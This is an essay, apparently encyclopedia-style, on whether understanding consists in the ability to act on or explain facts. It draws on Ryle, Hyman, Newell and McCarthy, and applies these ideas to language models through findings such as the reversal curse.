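# Understanding as the ability to act and to explain, and what it implies for AI systems

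## What it means to ask whether a system understands

An encyclopedia contains the fact that thin ice breaks, and a skater who knows that fact keeps to the edge of the pond. Someone could get the information from either the book or the skater, but only the skater knows it. A skater can also know it without understanding it. A child whose parents have warned her to stay away from the middle of the pond knows that thin ice breaks, but may have no idea why.

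The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that knowledge can be easy to acquire and isolated from other knowledge. A person can look out of the window and know that it is raining, yet know next to nothing about what rain is or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and it connects facts. Someone who understands why thin ice breaks can relate the thickness of the sheet to the load on it, so she can work out that crawling is safer than standing even if nobody ever told her. The distinction is not sharp, though. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge already takes some ability, since a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been green.

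Several scholars think Plato and Aristotle meant something close to understanding by *episteme*, which translators usually render as "knowledge". Modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge of single facts until Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig revived interest in understanding around the end of the twentieth century. AI systems that answer questions in fluent prose have now made the question practical. People who ask whether such a system understands something tend to test either whether it can act on the information or whether it can explain and justify it.

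### Words, reasons and subjects

"Understand" takes several kinds of object, and a system may do well with one kind and badly with another.

Someone who understands the word "ice" can use it properly and follow other people when they use it, which requires no physics. The Stanford entry mostly leaves out the understanding of words and languages. It is sensible to treat this separately from understanding why things happen, because a system that handles the word "ice" perfectly may still not understand why ice floats.

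Understanding why something is so can take very little. A person understands why the tumble-dryer isn't working once she sees that it is unplugged. Philosophers disagree about how much it takes in general. Suppose someone knows that the litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but has no idea how acid does that. Bradford Skow holds that this person does not yet understand why it turned red. Stephen Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. For example, people understand why their eyes are watering when they chop onions, but few of them could describe the mechanism. Paulina Sliwa's position, that there is some understanding in these cases but not a lot, seems the easiest to accept. It makes understanding a matter of degree, which also fits the way people talk.

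Understanding a subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, involves many facts and how they relate, so no single correct answer could show that someone understands it.

### Two tests and four cases

The test of use is the proposal that a system knows or understands something only if it can use it to act, infer and answer when relevant. The test of explanation is the proposal that a system understands something only if it can explain why it is so and give reasons for what it says.

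Earlier researchers defined understanding both by the ability to act and by the ability to explain. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, trace the emphasis on use to early AI researchers such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who defined understanding as the appropriate use of knowledge in a task. In education research, the standard classification of teaching goals treats understanding as comprehension, which a student shows by interpreting and explaining. Blaha and colleagues think no single test is enough, because a system can pass one and then fail when someone changes the question slightly.

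The two tests overlap a little, because explaining is one way a person can use what she knows. The contrast matters only if "use" refers to the other ways: choosing, predicting, solving, drawing conclusions, and applying a fact to a new case.

"Explanation" is also ambiguous. A subject explanation is an account of the matter itself, such as that ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes the ice less dense than the water around it. A self-explanation is an account of how one reached an answer or why one acted. A teacher who asks a pupil how he arrived at a wrong answer wants a self-explanation. Someone can get one kind right and the other wrong. A skater might correctly explain why thin ice breaks but be mistaken about why she stayed near the edge, if she really stayed there because her friends were standing on the bank. The test of explanation primarily requires subject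 explanations, but people often treat self-explanations as evidence of understanding too, and the two are easy to confuse with AI systems.

Since a system can have or lack each ability, there are four possible cases:

1. **Both abilities.** A car mechanic finds the fault in an engine of a type she has never seen, repairs it, and tells the owner what went wrong and why.
2. **Use only.** Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, the book from which the cautious skater comes, describes a wit who makes good jokes and detects bad ones but cannot cite any rules by which he does it.
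3. **Explanation only.** Ryle's counterpart is the soldier who endorses the strategic principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and cannot apply them in the field. To get a pure case, one has to add that he can also expound the principles and say why they are sound.
4. **Neither.** The encyclopedia belongs here. It may well print an explanation of why ice breaks, but it cannot answer a question about one, or do anything else in the light of it. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end is not much better off. Ryle says that such a child has done no more than begin to learn them, because knowing them properly includes being able to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

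Most of the philosophical argument is about the wit and the soldier. If the wit understands humour, then understanding doesn't always require the ability to explain, and if the soldier understands strategy, it doesn't always require the ability to act. The mechanic raises the separate question of whether having both abilities is enough for understanding.

A split between the ability to act and the ability to explain only counts if both abilities concern the same thing. Physics World's *Sporting knowledge* argues that an athlete knows what her own body can do, while a physicist knows how abstract bodies move in abstract space, and that neither person's knowledge is the other's with something added or removed. If that is right, the pair is not an example of use without explanation, because the athlete and the physicist understand different things.

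### What "requires" can mean

Someone who says that understanding requires the ability to explain may mean that the ability constitutes understanding, wholly or in part. Or they may mean only that it indicates understanding, so that its presence is evidence of understanding and its absence is evidence of a lack. For example, a high body temperature constitutes a fever, but a high thermometer reading only indicates one, because the thermometer may be broken.

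Being able to explain could be part of what understanding is or only an indicator of it, and the difference matters when someone fails a test. If it is part of understanding, a mechanic who truly cannot explain her repairs does not understand engines, however good the repairs are. If it is only an indicator, her failure to explain is evidence to weigh against the repairs, and it may have another cause, such as a poor vocabulary. The same distinction applies to success. Examiners treat a high mark in a law exam as evidence that the candidate understands the law, but hardly anyone thinks that understanding the law consists in getting the mark.

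A person can understand something without currently being able to act on it. A skater with a broken leg still knows that thin ice breaks, although she can't skate, let alone keep to the edge of a pond. So anyone who defends the test of use has to mean an ability that would show in suitable conditions, and a single failure to perform does not settle whether the ability is there.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues argue in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and current AI practice, that much of the quarrel about AI arises because people don't state whether they take performance to be understanding itself or evidence of it. They imagine two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, comparing two programs, one a look-up table and the other a formula. The scientists agree on every test score but disagree about which program understands falling objects better,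 because Dr Benchmark takes the scores to constitute understanding while Dr Decode takes them as indirect evidence about what is going on inside the programs.

The two imaginary scientists represent the two families of theory in the review. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, though philosophers differ over whether the relevant abilities are prediction or problem-solving, or the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Model-based accounts instead focus on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. Freeborn (2026) offers a recent version for neural networks in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He proposes that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to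 that thing and supports reliable prediction. He thinks current systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. His last condition involves an ability, and Chen and colleagues allow for hybrids that explicitly combine the two families.

One difficulty for model-based accounts of understanding is that a system might contain the right model and not benefit from it. Chen and colleagues describe a person who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though research might reveal that her brain encodes it. Few people would say that she understands the law, which counts against any model-based account that considers only what is stored. Ability-based accounts face a different problem, because nobody ever observes an ability in full. Observers see a finite number of performances and have to decide how far to generalise, and looking inside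 the system is one of the better ways to decide.

Both tests in this debate measure ability. On an ability-based account, passing one or both might constitute understanding, whereas on a purely model-based account even a very demanding test could only indicate it. On either account, some writers would also require that the system acquired its model or abilities through the right sort of contact with the thing understood, or that it has the relevant conscious experience. John Searle's Chinese Room, an imagined case of correct answers without understanding, has sustained these concerns.

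### Making a claim about an AI system precise

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how this works. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the predictions are good. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the final answer and tends to improve it on logic problems. A chain of thought reads like a self-explanation, but the way a model produces it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs change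 files, programs or other systems.

"Does AI understand physics?" is too loose a question to answer. Chen and colleagues propose five steps for tightening a question or claim of this kind:

1. Name the system. "Language models" is a whole class. One particular trained model is something narrower, and the same model with access to the internet is something else again. So is the unit made up of a model and the person who writes its instructions. Commercial products can blur these lines, since what looks like one model may pass questions to several.
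2. Name the target. A system can understand one part of a field and not another.
3. Name the notion of understanding: which abilities matter, or which internal properties, and whether history or experience matters too.
4. Check the evidence against the claim. Test scores bear directly on a claim about abilities and only indirectly on a claim about internal models. If the evidence is narrower than the claim, narrow the system or the target until they match.
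5. State the claim that is left.

The first step alone can change the verdict. Suppose a program keeps crashing because of an outdated component on the user's computer, and nothing in the program's code reveals this. A bare language model given only the code can list the usual causes of such crashes. The list may include the right cause, but the model can't tell which one it is. If the same model is connected to tools that run the program and inspect the computer, the resulting agent can find the outdated component, replace it, confirm that the crashes have stopped, and cite all this when the user asks why the program was crashing. If the question is whether the system understands why this program crashes, and understanding is defined by ability, the agent passes both tests and the bare model fails them.

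If the target is instead how an outdated component can make a program crash, the difference may vanish, because the bare model can perhaps explain that and apply it to new examples without any tools. A defender of a model-based account has a harder decision. The network is identical in both set-ups, so she has to say whether the error messages that the tools feed into it count as part of what the system has inside. The same difficulty arises with people. Chen and colleagues compare it to asking whether graduates understand formal logic when they have pencil and paper to hand.

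## Knowing a fact as being able to act on it

Most of the philosophical support for the test of use comes from an account of knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argued that to know something is to have a kind of ability. If he was right, understanding normally requires ability too, because it normally requires knowledge. For example, someone who understands why the middle of the pond is dangerous normally has to know that the ice there is thin.

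### Capacities and tendencies

Ryle thought that "know" and "believe" both describe what a person is able or likely to do, rather than anything going on in her at the moment. Someone who knows French, for example, still knows it while asleep. Ryle called a statement such as "John Doe knows French" an "inference-ticket", because anyone who has found out that it is true, and then sees John Doe read a French telegram, may infer that he made sense of it.

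Ryle rejected the idea that some hidden process in John Doe must make the statement "John Doe knows French" true. The only evidence for such a process, he said, would be the predictions that people can already make without assuming it exists. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his account. He made the same point about a wire that conducts electricity, but physicists who study the inside of wires can predict how a new alloy will behave before anyone tests it. His argument shows only that people can tell whether someone knows French without looking inside that person.

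For Ryle, the two verbs still differ, because "believe" expresses a tendency and "know" expresses a capacity to get something right. If a dog tends to howl at the moon, its neighbours should expect howling on a moonlit night, but if it merely can howl, they just shouldn't rule it out. Someone who believes something likewise tends to talk and act in certain ways, whether or not the belief is true.

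His example is a child learning to tell the time. A child who announces times at random may occasionally be right, but he can tell the time only if his reports regularly match the clock, wherever the hands are. One correct answer proves very little, since a child who says "twenty past four" all day will be right twice. To test whether a child can tell the time, someone has to move the hands and see whether his answer changes to match.

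The child can still make mistakes. Ryle asks only that a person with a capacity succeed reasonably often without relying on luck. A cricketer who scores four runs from a careless stroke is just lucky. Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but we don't count misspelling as a separate skill.

Ryle also argued from the way people talk that "know" belongs with words for skills, and "believe" with words for motives. People ask how someone knows a thing but why he believes it, just as they ask how a sailor ties a clove-hitch but why he always ties granny-knots. They describe beliefs, but not knowledge, as obstinate, wavering or fanatical. They call someone who fakes a skill a charlatan, and someone who fakes a motive a hypocrite. This usage suggests that knowledge is not just very confident belief, though facts about English can't settle what knowledge is.

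The skater is a harder case, because knowing and believing lead to the same behavior. A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin keeps to the edge and warns other skaters. He objects if someone says that the ice is thick, draws conclusions from its being thin, and shudders when he imagines falling in. A man who knows that it is thin, and cares about it, does all the same things. Yet Ryle says that "he keeps to the edge because he knows" is a quite different sort of explanation from "he keeps to the edge because he believes", though he doesn't say what the difference is.

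### Acting in the light of a fact

Ryle's account also seems to turn one piece of knowledge into many separate abilities. Skating warily, warning people, answering questions and dreading an accident have little in common, so it isn't obvious why the ability to do them all should count as a single piece of knowledge.

John Hyman offered an answer to both problems in *How Knowledge Works* (1999). Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, explains the answer and credits Michael Kremer with developing it as a reading of Ryle. The skater produces all his responses in the same manner, in the light of the fact that the ice is thin. Knowing the fact is the ability to do, think or feel things in that manner, whatever they are. Similarly, people can drive, carve or write letters carefully, and nobody thinks that being careful must be a separate activity alongside the driving.

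Hughes (2014), in *Is knowledge the ability to φ for the reason that p?*, states the thesis that a person S knows a fact p if and only if S can φ for the reason that p. Here φ stands for anything that S might do, think or feel.

The phrase "for the reason that" matters because a fact can explain what someone does without being his reason. Suppose Edmund keeps to the edge because the middle has thawed. This might mean only that there is no ice in the middle to skate on, which could be true even if Edmund hadn't noticed the thaw. Or the thaw might be his reason for keeping to the edge. Longworth calls the first kind of explanation external and the second internal, and only the internal kind requires Edmund to know about the thaw.

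Believing that there is a thaw is not enough for acting on that fact, and *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons* (Hornsby, 2007) shows why. The easy case is a false belief. Sam walks to Beech Street because he believes that Ann is waiting in a café there, but the café is somewhere else. In one sense he has a reason to go, since his action makes sense given what he believes. But Ann is not on Beech Street, so there is no such fact for him to act on.

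Adding a requirement that the belief be true is not enough. Someone can act on a true belief, and the fact can be a good reason for what he does, without his acting on the fact. In Hornsby's counterexample, a normally reliable friend tells another Edmund that the ice in the middle of the pond is dangerously thin. The friend has no idea whether it is, and wants to keep Edmund away from the middle for some purpose of his own. The ice happens to be thin, so Edmund has a true belief and good grounds for it. He keeps to the edge, but not because the ice is thin. If it had been a foot thick, the friend would have told him the same story and Edmund would have skated in the same place.

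Edmund is like a child who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Hornsby concludes that Edmund does not know the ice is thin, and that people act on facts only when they know them. This explains the difference that Ryle left unexplained. "Because he believes that the ice is thin" is true of both the misled skater and a skater who knows, but "because he knows" also implies that the thinness of the ice is part of why he acted.

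One of the two remaining problems with Hyman's formula comes from the word "can". Timothy Williamson points out that a man whose eyes are open can easily close them, and he would then be able to do things for the reason that they were closed. The formula therefore seems to imply that he knows his eyes are closed while they are still open. Hyman replies that nobody can act on a fact that doesn't obtain. But Longworth describes a similar case in which the fact does obtain. It is raining, and someone who hasn't noticed could find out by glancing at the window. The best response seems to be that knowledge has to be an ability the person already has, and this person only has the ability to acquire it. Ryle had already made this distinction, since a man who could learn to swim can "swim" in a much weaker sense than a man who has learned.

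The other problem is that some people may act on facts without knowing them. Dustin Locke changed the skating story to make this point, and Cunningham retells his version in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*. Edmund asks his mother about the ice. She inspected it that morning and correctly tells him that it is too thin. But the house is full of aliens disguised as his mother, any of whom would have told him that the ice was safe. Many philosophers would deny that Edmund knows the ice is thin, because he could easily have asked an alien. Yet he seems to stay off the ice because it is thin, since the state of the ice explains what his mother told him. Locke proposes that acting on a fact requires only that the fact help explain the person's belief. Hughes thinks that such cases refute Hyman.

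Cunningham replies that a fact can cause someone to do something, and can even be a good reason for doing it, without being the reason for which he does it. For example, a nervous man at the foot of a cliff may think his nerves are an excellent reason not to climb, but if he refuses only because he panics, he isn't acting on that reason. This is true, but Edmund isn't panicking, and he seems to consider the danger and respond to it sensibly. It may be easier to say that Edmund does know that the ice is thin, an option that Cunningham mentions with some sympathy but doesn't pursue. Both sides agree that the belief must be connected to the fact, and that this connection is missing for the skater with the lying friend. They disagree about how strong the connection has to be.

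### Pragmatist versions

American pragmatists connected thought with action long before Ryle. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce held that a belief establishes a habit of action, and that two beliefs differ only if they would lead people to act differently. He thought a person begins to inquire when doubt unsettles her habits. Peirce's account of belief is close to Ryle's account of it as a tendency, but it isn't an account of knowledge, because habits can rest on mistakes. The skater with the lying friend, for example, has as firm a habit of keeping to the edge as anyone.

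Hetherington's *Knowledge as Potential for Action* makes the bolder claim that all knowledge, including knowledge of truths, is knowledge of how to act. He calls this position practicalism and supports it with ideas adapted from Peirce and Ryle. If he is right, knowing that the ice is thin is the same kind of thing as knowing how to swim.

Chang, a philosopher of science, gives a more moderate version in *Active Knowledge*. He complains that philosophers treat knowledge as the possession of true statements, when much of what scientists know is how to do things, such as compute the path of a planet, measure temperature, or sequence DNA. He thinks knowledge of facts and ability depend on each other, and he doesn't try to reduce the first to the second. People have to learn to read before they can learn a fact from a book, and facts in turn help them do things. He borrows Ryle's contrast between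 having knowledge as a museum has exhibits and having it as a workshop has tools. In the workshop sense, having a piece of knowledge requires knowing how to use it when a problem calls for it.

Chang also holds that an ability counts as knowledge only if it involves coordinating one's movements and thoughts towards an aim. A healthy person can digest a three-course meal, as Paul Snowdon pointed out, but nobody would say that she knows how to digest it. Chang quotes Anthony Kenny's definition of knowledge as the ability to modify one's behaviour in indefinitely many ways relevant to one's goals. Kenny makes goals part of the definition, whereas Ryle mentions caring about the ice almost in passing.

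### People who know and do nothing

A skater with a broken leg will be able to skate again once it heals, but a paralysed skater may never again be able to skate, point or run for help, and still know just as well that the ice is thin.

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty for skills. Jason Stanley and Williamson describe a pianist who has lost her arms but apparently still knows how to play. Alva Noë replies that she still has the ability and has only lost the means to exercise it. Some people will find that a strained use of "ability".

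Knowledge of facts is easier to defend, because on Hyman's account it isn't tied to any one action. If the paralysed skater sees children running towards the pond, she can shout to them. If she can't speak either, she can still be afraid for them or conclude that they ought to turn back. She would lose the ability completely only if she could no longer think or feel anything in the light of the fact, and then it is doubtful that she would still know it. A sleeper, by contrast, keeps her abilities and can use them again when she wakes.

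If thoughts and feelings count as exercises of knowledge, as this reply holds, a person could know a great deal and never show it. This is a drawback, because an observer who sees no response can't safely conclude that the person lacks the knowledge.

A reckless skater may know that the ice in the middle is thin and go there anyway. This is why Ryle says that the man who keeps to the edge must also care whether the ice is thin or thick. The reckless skater would be a counterexample if knowledge were a tendency to keep to the edge, but it is a capacity, so he can have it without using it.

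Caring doesn't always lead to caution, either. An instructor teaching a rescue team to pull people out of frozen ponds heads straight for the middle because she knows that the ice there is thin. She knows the same thing as the cautious skater, but she does the opposite because she wants something different.

So no single action can serve as the test of whether someone knows a fact. A person watching from the bank can't tell whether a man gliding towards the thin ice in the middle is ignorant, reckless or planning an exercise. To find out, she has to give him a goal that knowing the fact would help him reach. She might ask him where it would be safe to park a van, or offer him ten pounds to find the thinnest patch. If he tries to get it right and fails, that is much better evidence of ignorance than the gliding was.

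### Knowledge as a conscious grasp

John Cook Wilson, professor of logic at Oxford until 1915, would have disagreed with Ryle's starting point. He thought the most basic form of knowing was apprehension, which is roughly being consciously aware of a fact. People also know things when they are asleep or thinking about something else. That standing knowledge is indeed a capacity, but it is the capacity to bring the fact to mind, and acting on the fact comes afterwards.

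Ryle once held almost the same view. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, reports that Ryle wrote in 1930 that someone may know a thing for years and think of it only a few times, much as someone may own property for years and seldom use it. By 1949 Ryle denied that there were any acts of apprehension, on the grounds that nobody ever observes another person performing one. Longworth doesn't find Ryle's reasons for changing his mind compelling.

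Longworth draws on Aristotle to defend Cook Wilson. Aristotle observed that sight produces nothing and only shows us what is there, yet we would hardly move without it. Sight makes it possible to walk round the furniture, but it is a separate ability from walking round it. Similarly, knowledge might be the ability to bring a fact to mind, while using that fact takes a separate ability to act for reasons.

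Forgetting gives this view some support. Suppose a man at a party sees a neighbour whose name he knows but can't recall. He can't greet her by name because he can't recall it, and it would be odd to say that he can't recall it because he can't greet her by name. Similarly, not knowing a fact explains why someone can't act on it, but being unable to act on it doesn't seem to explain not knowing it. If knowing a fact were simply being able to act on it, it is hard to see how lacking the knowledge could explain lacking the ability.

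Longworth notes that the ability to bring a fact to mind might be part of the wider ability to act, think and feel in light of it. Ryle would then be wrong to deny that apprehension exists, but could still hold that someone who only contemplates a fact has not fully used her knowledge.

Conscious awareness may not always be needed, either. An experienced skater may steer round a dark patch while deep in conversation, and it seems natural to say that he did so because the ice there was thin. But Longworth thinks it plausible that acting for a reason requires being aware of that reason. He would presumably have to say that the skater was dimly aware of the patch, or that such steering is not quite action for a reason.

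Longworth says counterexamples are unlikely to end the argument, because both sides expect anyone who knows a fact to have both abilities in normal cases. He also shows that Hornsby's skater example can't settle it. The example supports the claim that people who act on a fact know it, and Cook Wilson can agree with that. Ryle needs the converse, that knowing the fact is by itself enough to give someone the ability to act on it, and the example doesn't establish that.

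Longworth concedes that the question may look a little scholastic. It makes little difference to testing a skater's knowledge, since the ability to act on a fact constitutes knowledge on Ryle's view and is still a good indicator of it on Cook Wilson's. But it would matter a great deal for a creature that responded to facts just as people do but was not conscious. Such a creature would know nothing on Cook Wilson's account, while Ryle's account, as Hyman develops it, doesn't obviously exclude it from knowing things.

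### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Another challenge to Ryle's account is intellectualism, the view that ability itself depends on knowledge of facts. If this is right, Ryle explains things in the wrong order. Stanley and Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They added that she must also grasp this fact in a practical way, since someone who merely watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way to ride" may still be unable to ride.

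Intellectualists can point out that a person can have either know-how or ability without the other. The pianist without arms seems to have the know-how but not the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also describes David Carr's novice trampolinist, who performs a difficult somersault on his first attempt by sheer luck. He is evidently able to do it, but he doesn't know how.

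These cases count against the simple claim that knowing how to do something is being able to do it. They count much less against Ryle's view that know-how shows itself in many ways. Someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch can also imagine tying it, teach it, and spot what a clumsy pupil is doing wrong. The pianist could still do many of these things, but the lucky trampolinist couldn't.

Stanley and Williamson's view also risks a regress. Noë points out that grasping a statement already takes know-how, since one has to be able to use the concepts in it. If that know-how consisted in grasping further statements, it is hard to see how anyone could begin. Stanley and Williamson could reply that people grasp some facts without any prior skill, but they would need to explain how.

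Even if intellectualism is true, it doesn't threaten every ability-based account of knowledge equally. Hetherington can't accept it, because he explains knowledge of facts as know-how, and his account would be circular if know-how were in turn knowledge of facts. Hyman could accept it, because he explains knowledge of facts as an ability to use them as reasons, and not every ability is know-how. The ability to digest food isn't, and the ability to use facts as reasons may not be either, since nobody takes lessons in it.

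That combination is consistent but awkward. The Stanford entry quotes Ephraim Glick's example of a skilled cyclist whose sincere claims about how to balance are all false. If she knows a fact about how to balance, she can apparently use it for little besides riding. She can't state or teach it, and she may draw no conclusions from it. The skater, by contrast, can use the fact that the ice is thin for almost anything. Glick's example therefore suggests that skill and knowledge of facts are different after all.

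### What a knower needs

On the ability view, knowing a fact requires being able to respond to it in a range of ways. A smoke alarm can respond to smoke only by making a noise. Someone who knows that her kitchen is on fire can ring the fire brigade, shut the door, get the dog out, tell a neighbour what has happened and conclude that she won't be able to cook dinner. Nobody could list all her possible responses in advance, because they depend on what else she knows. The view sets no exact minimum for this range, so there will be borderline cases, such as a child who can state a rule but keeps breaking it. Ryle accepted this kind of vagueness, and thought that "knows French" was also vague but still useful.

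The responses must depend on the fact as well as cover a wide range. The skater with the lying friend can warn people, draw conclusions and keep to the edge, but he would do all of this whatever the ice was like. As with the child and the clock, we can check for dependence by varying the fact and seeing whether the responses change with it. They needn't follow the fact perfectly, but when they do follow it, that shouldn't be luck.

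Finally, the fact must be able to matter to something the knower is trying to do. The aim doesn't have to be safety, as the rescue instructor shows, and it doesn't have to be practical. A retired geographer who will never visit a frozen lake again may still want to correct a mistake in an atlas. But if a creature had no aims at all, not even answering a question correctly, it is hard to see what it would mean for it to treat the thinness of the ice as a reason for anything.

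## Stored information that a computer system cannot use

A program can contain a fact that never affects what the program does, so computer scientists had a practical reason to separate holding a fact from being able to act on it. In the early 1970s Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on a program called Merlin. Newell (1974) explained in *A Review of Research in Information Processing* that its purpose was to find out what a program needs to understand a domain of knowledge. Moore and Newell drew a definition from this work: a system understands a piece of knowledge if it uses that knowledge whenever appropriate.

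The word "whenever" makes this definition very demanding. Suppose a woman knows that her umbrella is in the car, forgets about it, and walks home in the rain. She didn't use her knowledge when it was appropriate, but she had it, and would have told anyone who asked where the umbrella was. It seems better to treat the definition as an ideal, which a system approaches as it uses the knowledge on more of the occasions that call for it.

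### Newell's definition of knowledge

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) developed the idea into a general account of what knowledge is. Like Ryle, he pointed out that people can predict each other's behavior without knowing each other's inner workings. For example, someone may be confident that a friend will fix the car because the friend knows about cars. Such predictions are based only on what the friend wants, knows and can do.

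They also rely on what Newell called the principle of rationality, that a system selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. He used this principle to define a system's knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to it that makes its behaviour follow from its goals.

Newell mentions a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. Suppose this program is a queen ahead and keeps giving check with the same two moves. A player may claim a draw once the same position has occurred three times, so the opponent claims one. An observer who assumes the program's goal is to win can see that it had other good moves, and that it would have played one of them if it had known that a third repetition would allow a draw. The observer therefore concludes that the program didn't know this, even if the full rules of chess are in a text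 file on the same computer.

Newell used "can't" in a strong sense. The program lacks the knowledge only if its current processes, working on its current data, would never lead it to the right move, however long they ran. A program that repeats the position because it is running out of time might still know the rule.

On this account, nobody can point to where the knowledge is in a computer's memory. A diagram of a chess position has only 64 squares, but there is no obvious end to the facts a good player could get from it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn and whether it could if the bishop moved. The player works these out as she needs them. Knowledge therefore requires both data and processes that can draw the relevant facts from it.

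Newell summed up the relation in a slogan, "Representation = Knowledge + Access". In his sense, a representation is a system that delivers knowledge in a form that can guide action, which takes computation. For example, suppose a printed telephone directory lists 100,000 entries in alphabetical order. A reader can find a given person's number in at most 17 looks by opening the book in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. But to find out whose number is written on a scrap of paper, she has to check the entries one by one, about 50,000 of them on average. A second directory with the same entries in numerical order would contain the same knowledge, but it would give her different access to it and make the second search as easy as the first.

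Newell attributed knowledge to data more readily than to programs, though. He thought that a designer who says a table holds certain knowledge means only that some process could use the table to choose actions. In his view, the table holds that knowledge even if the designer hasn't found such a process, or if the process would be too slow to be worth running. By that standard, an encrypted phone directory holds knowledge of everyone's number even if nobody has the key. It is clearer to call this stored information, and to say that a system knows something only if its own processes can use the information.

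Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. In *Does GPT Really Get It?* (2024), a system "knows" an algorithm if it has a representation of it in long-term memory, and understands the algorithm to the extent that it can manipulate that representation to answer questions. Rancourt (2016) defines understanding a subject as the ability to extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about the subject.

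An obvious objection to Newell's principle is that it credits systems with too much knowledge. If a woman knows the axioms of arithmetic, on his account she also knows everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved. Newell accepted this and replied that his account is an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone can find the bedroom in her own house, but badly for predicting whether she remembers a telephone number she has just looked up, because that depends on how her memory works.

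So a system can improve either by gaining knowledge or by getting better at using what it has. Newell's example of the second was Hans Berliner's backgammon program, which became much stronger when Berliner changed how it combined its assessments of a position, although the change added nothing to what anybody knew about backgammon.

### Reciting a definition

John McCarthy, who helped found AI research in the 1950s, made a similar point about students. In a 1980 note headed "Understanding", he observed that it is much easier to learn to repeat the definition of a continuous function than to understand it. The definition says that a function f is continuous at a point a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(a)| < ε whenever |x − a| < δ. Roughly, the output can be kept as close to f(a) as desired by keeping the input close enough to a.

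McCarthy (1984), in *Understanding and Other Mental Terms*, suggested testing whether a student understands the definition of continuity by asking her to prove that f(x) = x is continuous at 0. If she says "take δ = ε", she has understood the definition, even if she couldn't handle a harder function. Her answer works because the assumption, |x| < δ, is then the same as what she has to show, |x| < ε. A student who picks a fixed δ, such as 0.1, has not understood the definition. If ε is 0.01, then x = 0.05 is within δ of 0, but f(x) = 0.05 is not within ε of 0. McCarthy concluded that understanding a sentence at least involves being able to draw sufficiently obvious conclusions from it.

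He would also have settled for a student who couldn't produce the right δ but could accept it when someone else proposed it, and reject wrong ones. Similarly, people who know about cars should object to a story in which a mechanic reinflates the left front carburettor, even if they couldn't repair a car.

McCarthy mistakenly added that the student should reject δ = ε/2. If |x| < ε/2, then |f(x)| < ε, so that answer is as good as δ = ε. Nobody would infer that McCarthy, who had a doctorate in mathematics, didn't understand continuity. He made a slip in an informal note and would surely have corrected it if asked to check.

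### The reversal curse

Whatever a language model stores about a person is spread across the network's internal numbers, not listed on a page as in a directory. As with the directory, though, access to that information depends on where one starts.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained the existing model further, on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The name always came before the description for some facts and after it for others.

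When the test questions followed the order of the training text, the model gave the right description for 50% of the name-first facts and the right name for about 97% of the description-first facts. When the questions reversed that order, it answered almost none of either kind correctly, and after a description it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

The same researchers also tested GPT-4, then the leading model, on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. The Cruise example is now so famous that a newer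 model's success on it would prove little.

If the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" is in the prompt, a model can easily say who composed the work. It fails when it has to retrieve the fact from training, so the failure isn't one of logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the network processes A, so that A leads to B, but creates no pressure to change how it processes B. If that's right, the network can retrieve the fact from A but not from B.

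Later work supports this diagnosis, since changing the training removes much of the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on copies with the order of the words or names reversed, which made the models much better at reversed questions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared facts models learn from fine-tuning with facts they read in the prompt. The models generally handled reversals better when the facts were in the prompt. They also got better at reversing the fine-tuned facts when the researchers had a model read the facts and draw conclusions from them, then added those conclusions to the training text.

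The direction of prediction also matters. Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a model, LLaDA, to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line of Chinese poetry, LLaDA supplied the previous line almost as well as the next, while GPT-4o was far better at supplying the next line than the previous one. The reversal curse therefore seems to come from a common way of training language models, and needn't affect every neural network.

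### Biographies that a model memorised but could not use

In the reversal experiments, the models could at least answer questions in one direction. In part 3.1 of the series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained models that memorised facts almost perfectly but couldn't answer ordinary questions about them in either direction.

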